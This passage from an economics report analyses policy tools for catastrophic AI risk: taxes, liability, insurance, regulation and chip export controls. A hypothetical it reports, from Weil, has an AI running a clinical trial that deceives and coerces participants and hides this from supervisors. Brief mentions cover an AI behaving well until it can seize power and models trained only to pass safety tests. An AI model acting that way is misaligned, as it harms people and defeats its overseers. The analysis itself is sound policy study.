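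The best point to charge depends on the kind of harm. If a model causes a little harm each time someone uses it, a tax on use makes sense. Once a developer releases a model without safeguards for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so Faivre and Cen favour charging for harms from such releases earlier, close to the activity that creates them. A government could also cut the tax on models that pass safety tests, which would give developers a reason to reduce the danger itself, though they might instead train their models to pass the tests.

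Developers can also avoid a tax by moving. A data centre that leaves Ohio to escape a tax on its water use stops using Ohio's water, but a training run that moves abroad to escape a tax on extinction risk still endangers Americans, and the United States loses the revenue. An effective tax on extinction risk therefore needs agreement between countries or some leverage over foreign developers, such as export controls on chips.

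Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe as "inherently speculative" and warn that firms may treat a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on. In Pigou's theory, this is acceptable if the fee covers the harm. The warning matters when the fee is too low, because a firm that has paid may feel less obliged to take further care.

### When a limit beats a tax

A government can also limit a harmful activity instead of taxing it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches when the regulator does not know how much cutting back would cost firms.

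Suppose that when demand is strong, the first unit of computing power is worth $120 million to AI firms and each further unit is worth $1 million less. When demand is weak, the first unit is worth only $80 million. The regulator has to choose a policy without knowing whether demand is strong or weak. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best possible outcome, in millions of dollars.

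| | Tax of $40 million a unit | Tax of $60 million a unit | Limit of 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm of $40 million a unit, strong demand | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Steady harm of $40 million a unit, weak demand | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $10 billion disaster past 60 units, strong demand | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion disaster past 60 units, weak demand | 600 | 1,600 | 0 |

When each additional unit does the same harm, a tax of $40 million per unit is ideal. Firms use 80 units if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak, stopping in each case where another unit would do more harm than good. The limit of 60 units is too strict when demand is strong and too loose when it is weak.

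When disaster occurs just past 60 units, the limit is ideal. Under the $40 million tax, firms with strong demand use 80 units and cause the disaster. The $60 million tax prevents that, but if demand is weak, firms use only 20 units and give up $1.6 billion in benefits they could have gained safely.

For cases where harm rises smoothly, Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a tax over a limit:

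σ² × (*c* – *b*) / 2*c*²

Here σ is the regulator's typical error in estimating what a unit is worth to firms, *c* is how fast that value falls as firms use more units, and *b* is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises. If every unit does the same harm, *b* is 0. With σ at 20 and *c* at 1, the tax is then better by $200 million, as in the table. If each unit instead did $2 million more harm than the one before, *b* would be 2 and the limit would be better by $200 million.

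A limit therefore suits AI if the danger jumps at some level of ability and regulators know roughly where. The jump could come when a model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, or to improve itself faster than its developers can check it. But suppose regulators know only that the $10 billion disaster lies somewhere between 0 and 250 units, with each point equally likely. Each unit then adds a 0.4% chance of disaster, or $40 million of expected harm. This is the same steady harm as in the top half of the table, where a tax works better than a limit.

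The case for a limit is stronger when people can tell that they are approaching a dangerous threshold, for example because tests show a model getting better at the dangerous task. But a limit on computing power has the same weakness as a tax on it, because a developer can build a more dangerous model while staying within the limit.

### When a firm cannot pay

Under liability, a firm pays only after its product has done harm, so the firm estimates the risk beforehand and the government doesn't have to. The firm usually knows more about its own systems than any official does, but a court can't collect more than the firm owns.

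Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this limit affects the care that firms take. In a simple version, a firm worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm. Spending $1 billion on safety leaves a risk of 0.1%, and each doubling of the spending halves the risk. If the firm spends *x* billion dollars, it expects to lose 1/*x* billion dollars in damages, so it minimises its total cost, *x* + 1/*x*, by spending $1 billion. If it could pay for all the harm, it would minimise *x* + 100/*x* by spending $10 billion.

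| | Firm that can pay $1 trillion | Firm that can pay $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Damages the firm expects to pay | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm to everyone | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Safety spending plus expected harm | $101 billion | $20 billion |

The firm worth $1 trillion takes as much care as it would if the harm were 1% of its true size, so it spends a tenth of the right amount and leaves ten times as much risk as it should. If it moved the project into a subsidiary worth $10 billion, the subsidiary would spend only $100 million, and the risk would rise to 1%.

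Shavell (2005) adds that firms with too few assets engage in dangerous activities too often. In the example, a release worth $15 billion should not happen, because it costs society $20 billion even with the best precautions. The firm worth $1 trillion goes ahead anyway because its own costs are only $2 billion.

Victims may also fail to win damages that a firm could afford. US developers are already liable for negligence that causes injury or property damage, according to an article in Lawfare. But the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), courts do not count deciding not to build the system as one. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, the victim may have no precaution to name. Under strict liability, which US law applies to activities such as blasting,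 the injurer pays whether or not it was careless. This rule would give developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has yet invented.

### Making firms pay for near misses

Even under strict liability, a firm would not pay for the largest harms, because it would be bankrupt or the courts would be gone. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes making firms pay for these risks earlier, when they cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe the firm risked.

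Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million.

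This calculation is correct only if a near miss is certain to happen. If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing one, its developer expects to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. To make up for the cases without a near miss, the court would have to award $20 billion. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to award $2 trillion, which would bankrupt the firm, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare, as they would be with a system that behaved well until it could seize power.

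The scheme might even make warnings rarer, because a developer could train its models to avoid embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would address this by awarding punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. In the clinical trial, that means awarding them for the deception but perhaps not for an ordinary dosing error.

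The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, and an estimate of 0.02% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because the jury has seen how the system failed. This is a fair reason to prefer juries to regulators, but it doesn't show that the jury's estimate would be accurate.

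Current US law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and judges are wary of awards that far exceed the victims' losses. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times those losses. There is also no precedent for making a defendant pay for a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let developers know the rules before the first case.

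Some harms have no defendant a court could hold responsible. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that does harm. Meta's decision helped cause the harm, but no court would make Meta pay. Foreign developers may also be out of reach unless their governments agree to enforce American judgments.

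### Insurance against correlated losses

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor cover the required amount itself could not deploy the model. Requiring insurance puts an insurer's money at stake as well as the developer's. It also makes the developer pay for risk from the first day, even if its managers think the danger is imaginary.

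*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory liability insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and can make it worse when they cannot. An insurer that can check a lab's safety work can offer a lower premium for doing more. Otherwise, the lab pays the same premium however careful it is, and has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Shavell suggests that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring firms to hold a minimum of their own assets may work better, though that can shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile.

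Insurance also depends on most customers not claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million to an AI-assisted attack. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never face more than 140, so $140 million is enough to cover a bad year. Now suppose all 10,000 companies rely on the same AI model, with a 1% annual chance that a single flaw leads to a successful attack on every one of them. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. If holding $10 billion in reserve costs 5% a year, it adds $500 million to annual premiums, five times the average claims.

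Insurers already find losses from ordinary cyberattacks hard to model. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*, the US Treasury official said that insurers' models can give very different results for extreme cyber losses. Insurers have responded by tightening policy wording and broadening exclusions.

Insurers are starting to treat AI in the same way. The scholar Josephine Wolff told EconoFact (2026) that they are asking whether to exclude some AI risks from existing policies, since AI will affect nearly everything they insure. Trout, a researcher at a company that sells AI insurance, reports that some insurers have begun excluding AI risks and that start-ups are moving in to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways to verify how safe its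 customers were. The think tank recommends that the government start by building a database of AI incidents, so that insurers can learn how often losses occur and how large they are.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together. A $5 billion policy would cover many failures of AI products, but only 0.005% of a $100 trillion harm. The GovAI report treats catastrophic risk as a separate problem that needs its own arrangements.

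*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the leading AI companies would own together. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. Because each member would help to pay for the others' accidents, each would have a reason to watch the others. The members could still lose only their own money, so a mutual insurer worth $5 trillion would have five times as much incentive to prevent $100 trillion of harm as a firm worth $1 trillion, but only a twentieth as much as it should.

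### Nuclear power and terrorism

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers could not cover a disaster. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear power companies buy insurance up to a limit and freed them from liability beyond it, leaving the public to bear the rest. If an AI firm's liability were capped at $10 billion, the firm would take only as much care to avoid $100 trillion of harm as to avoid $10 billion of harm.

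Weil thinks that this bargain does not suit AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can require the precautions that operators might neglect once their liability is limited. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of ability, so he wants developers to remain liable for as much of the extreme risk as they or their insurers can bear. Limiting liability makes sense if the aim is to ensure that victims receive some compensation, but it is a poor way to prevent accidents.

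After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers could not price terrorism either, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism and to pay the first part of any claims. Above a threshold, the government pays most of the rest. If total losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury recovers its money through surcharges on later premiums.

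The scheme would not automatically cover an AI disaster. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents at US companies probably don't count as terrorism, and called for a separate federal scheme to share insurers' cyber losses. An AI system's escape from control would fit the definition even less. A federal guarantee also restores part of the original externality, because taxpayers bear losses that firms and their insurers would otherwise have to consider.

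*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a different part of the terrorism scheme, its annual loss-estimation exercise. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers have to estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. An earlier exercise put the losses from an attack on nuclear power plants at more than $240 billion. Only small insurers are exempt, and the whole scheme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

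Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for severe AI disasters. The research organisation RAND has run war games in which people lose control of an AI system, but these do not produce systematic estimates of the losses. Insurers have the staff to make such estimates and are used to making them. Writing the scenarios could also reveal precautions worth taking at once, even if the estimates were poor.

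The exercise assumes that the disaster happens and estimates only its cost. It would therefore supply one of the two numbers that a Pigouvian tax needs, but leave the other, the probability, as uncertain as before. It would help most with disasters that resemble past ones, such as the loss of a cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, but point out that people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the market recovered with government backing for the largest losses. The method does not work at all for extinction, because there would be no claims to add up.

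### Safety rules made in advance

If firms cannot pay for the harm and insurers will not cover it, the government can tell firms what precautions to take. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether rules or lawsuits work better: who knows more about the danger, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For a catastrophe, injurers' inability to pay and the lack of anyone to bring a lawsuit both favour rules. However, the labs understand their models better than officials do, which favours lawsuits.

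In the example of the firm worth $1 trillion, a regulator can misjudge the ideal safety spending by a wide margin and still do better than liability alone. Under liability alone, the firm spends $1 billion on safety, and the total cost to society is $101 billion. The ideal spending is $10 billion, which brings the total down to $20 billion. If the regulator wrongly requires $5 billion, the total is $25 billion. If it wrongly requires $30 billion, the total is about $33 billion. Any requirement between $1 billion and $100 billion keeps the total below $101 billion.

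That result assumes that the firm spends the money on precautions that work. If the rule forces it to spend another $9 billion on useless paperwork, the total rises to $110 billion. Wasted spending is the more serious danger with AI. Weil points out that rules are good at spreading known safety practices but poor at making firms discover new ones, and AI safety still depends on discoveries. Rules can also be too strict. He says regulation has almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, even though nuclear power is much safer than coal or gas.

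Industry can also influence regulation in its favour, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a rule would cost each of five AI firms $2 billion and spare each American an expected loss of $100. The public would gain $34 billion and the firms would lose only $10 billion. But each firm would lobby hard to avoid losing $2 billion, while hardly anyone would write to Congress over $100. Taxes face the same pressure. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower rates, and warn that an AI tax might pass only in a form that protects established firms.

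Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using safety regulation and liability together is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. A minimum standard can stop a firm with few assets from taking too little care, and the threat of lawsuits can push a firm to take cheap extra precautions that it knows about. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but criticizes some opponents of regulation for now presenting liability as a reason not to regulate. Regulation is most needed where a lawsuit would come too late or could not identify who was responsible, as with a published model that anyone can modify. Weil himself thinks that such models may need direct regulation, and that labs may need government help to keep foreign states from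 stealing their systems.

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a tax on AI, but its purpose is to subsidise human education, which people may neglect if machines reduce the rewards for it. He also says that higher safety standards could be encouraged even without formal government regulation. US courts already consider industry standards when deciding whether a firm was negligent, so a voluntary standard that most labs follow can put pressure on the rest. That pressure has less effect on a firm that doesn't expect to survive an accident, and labs that write the standard themselves may set it low.

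*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark, proposes a system meant to avoid both ignorant officials and self-serving standards. Elected governments would decide what AI firms must achieve, and government-licensed private regulators would compete to work out how. Each AI firm would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The competition could encourage better testing methods, but a firm might also pick the most lenient regulator. To prevent that, the government would have to withdraw the licences of regulators that let dangerous systems through. For product faults, it could judge regulators by their clients' accident records, but a regulator that tolerated a one-in-1,000 annual risk of catastrophe would probably have a clean record for centuries.

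## National security in a cost-benefit analysis

Governments also regulate AI to protect national security. CNAS lists three American security interests in AI: preventing misuse, keeping AI systems under control and staying ahead of rivals, particularly China. The first two resemble the catastrophic risks discussed so far, because nearly every country gains if nobody builds a pandemic virus. The third is different, since the United States can be ahead only if China is behind.

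### A public good that can harm the neighbours

National security is a public good within a country, like a flood wall. But a flood wall doesn't make people in other countries less safe, whereas the security a missile provides is relative, because it comes partly from making someone else less safe.

Suppose country A spends $50 billion a year on an AI system for planning attacks. Its citizens gain security they value at $80 billion, while country B's citizens lose security they value at $80 billion. The table compares this with other choices, in billions of dollars a year.

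| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds an attack system | +30 | –80 | –50 |
| Both build one | –50 | –50 | –100 |
| A spends $50 billion fixing flaws in hospital software, worth $80 billion | +30 | 0 | +30 |

In a cost-benefit analysis that covers only A, the attack system and the software repairs both pass with the same score. For the two countries together, the attack system produces a net loss of $50 billion. If B then builds its own, the gains in security cancel out and each country is $50 billion worse off, like the two firms that both chose to be fast.

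Weapons can still benefit both sides if they deter a war. If the two attack systems cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion war by two percentage points, they save an expected $100 billion, which equals their cost. If they make war more likely, the total is worse than the table shows.

### Whose welfare counts

Suppose an American firm can make an AI chip for $10,000 and sell it for $30,000 to a buyer in a rival country, who would have paid up to $45,000. The chip also strengthens the rival's armed forces, which is worth $30,000 to the rival but costs Americans $25,000 in lost security and their allies $5,000.

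| Who counts | Net gain from the sale |
|---|---|
| The seller | +$20,000 |
| All Americans | –$5,000 |
| Americans and their allies | –$10,000 |
| Everyone, including the rival | +$35,000 |

The sale looks best in the last row because the military gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the ordinary surplus of buyer and seller. An analyst who counted everyone equally would approve it. But if the chip helped someone make a pandemic virus, the rival's citizens would be in danger too, and no country's gain would offset the losses.

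Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance now back in force, US agencies should focus on effects on American citizens and residents. That gives a clear answer for the chip, but it leaves out allies, whose help the United States may need. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* models great powers that value both their own prosperity and the political allegiance of smaller states. In such a model, an ally's losses can matter to a great power because they might drive the ally towards the other side, even if the great power doesn't care about the welfare of the ally's citizens as such.

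### The security externality of trade

The political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield described the wider problem in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade makes both countries richer, and each can spend part of its gain on arms. Trade with an adversary therefore harms a country's security and trade with an ally improves it, but the traders ignore both effects. Gowa and Mansfield found that allies do trade more with each other.

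In the example, the firm earns $20,000 and has no reason to count the $25,000 loss to other Americans. An export tax of $25,000 a chip would make the firm bear that loss and stop the sale. In December 2025 President Trump instead said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. On a $30,000 chip the fee is $7,500, so the firm would still make $12,500 and go ahead with the sale. The fee moves money from the firm to the government, but Americans as a whole still lose $5,000. Like a tax on computing power, the fee does not depend on how dangerous the buyer's use is.

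Alekseev's *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* works out the best export tax for goods with both military and civilian uses. In the simple case of two countries, the tax depends on two measures. Military centrality is how much a good contributes to military supplies, including through products made from it. Distortion centrality is how much taxing the good would worsen inefficiencies elsewhere in the economy. A good with high military centrality should be taxed heavily unless the tax would do too much damage at home.

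Even states at war don't always block trade with each other. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* describes how Britain kept trading with its enemies in the First World War until October 1, 1918, six weeks before the Armistice. When the war began, it restricted only a fifth of the goods it eventually banned. Such trade can make sense if the seller gains more from the money than the enemy gains from the goods before the war ends. AI chips are a harder case because a buyer can put them to military use within months.

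### Controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted all countries into tiers and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a later government letter that required a licence for any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners.

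In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended its presumption against selling the H200 to China and began to judge license applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows sellers to ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers, and requires them to show that the exports won't delay American orders. With the fee, the policy combines a price and a quantity limit.

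Chinese firms could still rent chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of onward shipment. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

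### What the controls cost

The most direct cost of export controls is lost producer surplus. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models a complete end to American chip sales to China. In this scenario, American firms would at first lose $77 billion in sales, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. Firms in South Korea would gain $21 billion, the European Union $15 billion, Taiwan $14 billion and China $9 billion. An analysis that counts gains to allies would subtract most of those gains from the American loss.

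The lost surplus is smaller than the lost sales. If the chips would have cost $40 billion to make, the sellers lose $37 billion of surplus. ITIF (2025) also predicts almost 500,000 fewer jobs in related industries. Workers who find other jobs lose only the difference in pay and the time spent looking.

Share prices offer another measure, since they reflect the profits investors expect in future years. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, cites an analysis by the New York Federal Reserve which found that export controls cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion. This single loss covers many years, so an analyst can't add it to ITIF's yearly figure. Controls now cover far more than chips. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to them doubled between 2010 and 2024.

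Lower sales could also leave chip firms with less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports that a study of American chip firms found no such effect so far. The AI boom may have made it easier for these firms to replace lost Chinese customers than it would be in a slump.

### Smuggling and substitutes

Export controls reduce a rival's computing power only to the extent that the rival can't replace the chips they block. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips.

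Suppose that without controls China would buy a million American chips a year, and that each would earn its seller a surplus of $20,000 and do $25,000 of harm to American security. A ban that worked perfectly would cost sellers $20 billion and prevent $25 billion of harm. Now suppose that smugglers still deliver 300,000 chips, which earn the American maker its usual surplus because it sold them to a middleman abroad, and that Chinese manufacturers respond to the ban by making another 200,000.

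| | Perfect ban | Leaky ban |
|---|---|---|
| American chips no longer sold | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Fall in chips available to China | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Surplus lost by American sellers | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| Security gained | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Net gain to Americans | $5 billion | –$1.5 billion |

With smuggling, the ban does more harm than good, although each chip it keeps from China is worth denying. If inspectors stopped all the smuggling, the ban would deny China 800,000 chips and its benefits would equal its costs, not counting the cost of the inspectors.

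The balance would get worse over time if the ban made Chinese factories raise their output by another 200,000 chips every year. By the fourth year, with smuggling unchanged, the ban would no longer reduce China's supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that controls may even speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. But only the growth that the ban causes counts against it, and China might build the same factories anyway for its own security.

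Officials who favoured selling the H200 to China thought sales would keep American technology dominant. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That works only if Chinese firms choose the American chips over their own. On the day the bureau posted the January rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks had said China was rejecting the H200.

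### What a lead is worth

The United States gets a longer lead in AI in return for these costs. The $25,000 in the example stands for the value of that lead, but nobody knows the real figure. Leads have no market price, and surveys can't help much when respondents don't know what a rival would do after catching up.

Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, study the performance gap that denying chip exports might create. If chips double in performance every two years, a country that can get only four-year-old designs can still do the same work, but it must pay for four times as many chips and more electricity.

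The rest depends on how the leader uses the time. American labs could use six months to test a dangerous system thoroughly before a rival can build one, or to extend their lead. CNAS warns that the United States could lose its position if it pauses to solve the problems of misuse and control. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that racing without safeguards undermines national security in the short and long run. If that is right, controls combined with safety rules could be worth much more than controls alone.

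A lead in capability may not leave a country better off. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compete on the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains $1 trillion a year from AI but loses $600 billion to such incidents ends up behind a slower country that gains $800 billion and loses $200 billion. On this view, precautions add to national power because they reduce these losses.

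Someone must also decide how much danger a lead justifies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies use an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that nuclear power should kill at most one person in 10,000 a year, about the risk people accept in daily life, and should aim for a far lower rate. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. An AI company may instead estimate the value of a lead, sell the systems that provide it and set the acceptable risk itself.

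### Break-even analysis

When analysts can't estimate how much a security measure would reduce a risk, they can work out how much it would have to. The US Department of Homeland Security uses this break-even analysis for rules against terrorism. Suppose a measure costs $20 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. It must reduce the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least:

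$20 billion / $10 trillion = 0.2 percentage points

Someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year should support the measure if it would remove a fifth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject it, since even eliminating the risk would save only $10 billion a year. They still disagree about the probability, but both know that their decision depends on it.

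The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used this method to criticize much of the security spending that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Full-body scanners, for example, were expected to cost $1.2 billion a year at American airports. Mueller and Stewart assumed that a successful bombing would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion, and that scanners would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. At the midpoints, $26 billion and 7.5%, scanners would save about $2 billion for each attack that would otherwise succeed. They would therefore be worth their cost only if, without them, more than one attack would succeed every two years. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated that to justify its cost, the whole increase in homeland security spending would have to prevent more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb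 in Times Square.

The method is easier to abuse for AI because the possible loss has no obvious upper limit. The table shows how the threshold for justifying a $20 billion measure falls as the imagined catastrophe grows.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Required fall in its yearly probability |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $100 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |
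| $3,400 trillion (the death of every American) | 0.0006 percentage points |

In the last row, the measure needs to prevent the catastrophe only once in 170,000 years. Nobody can show that a programme fails to do that, so an official could use the figure to defend almost any spending. Such a low threshold is a reason to look for evidence that the measure works, but does not show that it does.

Several agencies can also claim the same reduction in risk. If the yearly risk is 1% and ten programmes each need to cut it by 0.2 percentage points, together they need a cut of 2 points, which is twice the entire risk. Each programme can still look reasonable when its supporters present it alone.

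A measure can pass the test and still waste most of its money. Suppose the $20 billion version would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and a $2 billion version would cut it by 0.25. The larger version passes because it reduces expected losses by $30 billion. But its extra $18 billion reduces the risk by only another 0.05 percentage points, worth $5 billion, so the smaller version is better by $13 billion.

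The analyst must also subtract any danger the measure adds. The leaky chip ban costs sellers $14 billion a year. To justify that cost by preventing a $10 trillion war, it would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.14 percentage points. It might instead raise that chance, if a government that expects to fall behind decides to fight while it still can. A ban also reduces trade, which leaves both sides with less to lose from a war.

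### Why such analysis is rare

American law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Executive Order 12866, which tells agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, also exempts most military and foreign affairs rules. The order covers rules on the export of non-defence goods, including AI chips, but other exemptions apply to those rules.

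The January 2026 chip rule shows how little analysis a rule can receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security classed it as significant under the order. Citing the export control statute, the bureau issued it without a proposal or a comment period, which also removed the duty to study its effect on small firms. The rule was exempt from a separate order on cutting regulation because its main direct benefit was national security. The bureau estimated that companies would file 100 more licence applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on paperwork. It did not quantify the sales the rule would permit or the harm those sales might do to national security. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the bureau is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027.

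Some of these exemptions have reasons behind them. If the government announced a chip ban six months ahead, buyers would stockpile chips before it began. But the need for speed justifies only delaying the analysis, which the government could publish after the rule takes effect.

Secrecy is harder to get around. Evidence that a rival is using American chips to design weapons may come from a spy, and publishing it would expose the spy. Officials can do the calculation in private, but outside economists can't check their figures, and an agency that wants a larger budget has little reason to look for mistakes that favour it.

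Adversaries also adapt to defences, unlike the road hazards a crash barrier guards against, so protecting one target may shift an attack to another. Suppose an attacker can use AI to disable either a port, which would cost the public $10 billion, or a rail network, which would cost $8 billion. Protecting the port saves $10 billion if the attacker gives up, but only $2 billion if the attacker switches to the rail network. Analysts can't determine from records of past attacks how often attackers will switch, because past attackers chose their targets in response to the defences of the time.

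### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In December 2026, a discovery by AI companies raised several of these problems at once. On December 2, US agencies disclosed that the companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

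The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The companies paid for the discovery, but most of its consequences fall on others. Banks, hospitals and phone makers must now replace their encryption sooner than they planned. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own replacement up from several years away to the first half of 2027, so they bear a small part of this cost.

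Much of the work would have been done anyway, so the cost of the discovery is the cost of doing it early. Suppose the country would have spent $100 billion on new encryption in five years and now spends it at once. At a 5% interest rate, the later spending has a present value of $78 billion, so spending early adds $22 billion, plus any premium for rushed work. Some owners will also have to scrap equipment before it wears out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also argues that delay raises costs and disrupts essential systems, according to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

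If an enemy who exploited the weaknesses could do $1 trillion of harm, spending the $22 billion breaks even when it cuts the chance of that harm by 2.2 percentage points. Whether it cuts the chance that much depends on who else would have found the weaknesses. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a hostile state would have found the weaknesses next year, the early warning is worth far more than it costs. But if nobody would have found them before the planned replacement, the discovery added a $22 billion expense and created a secret that might leak.

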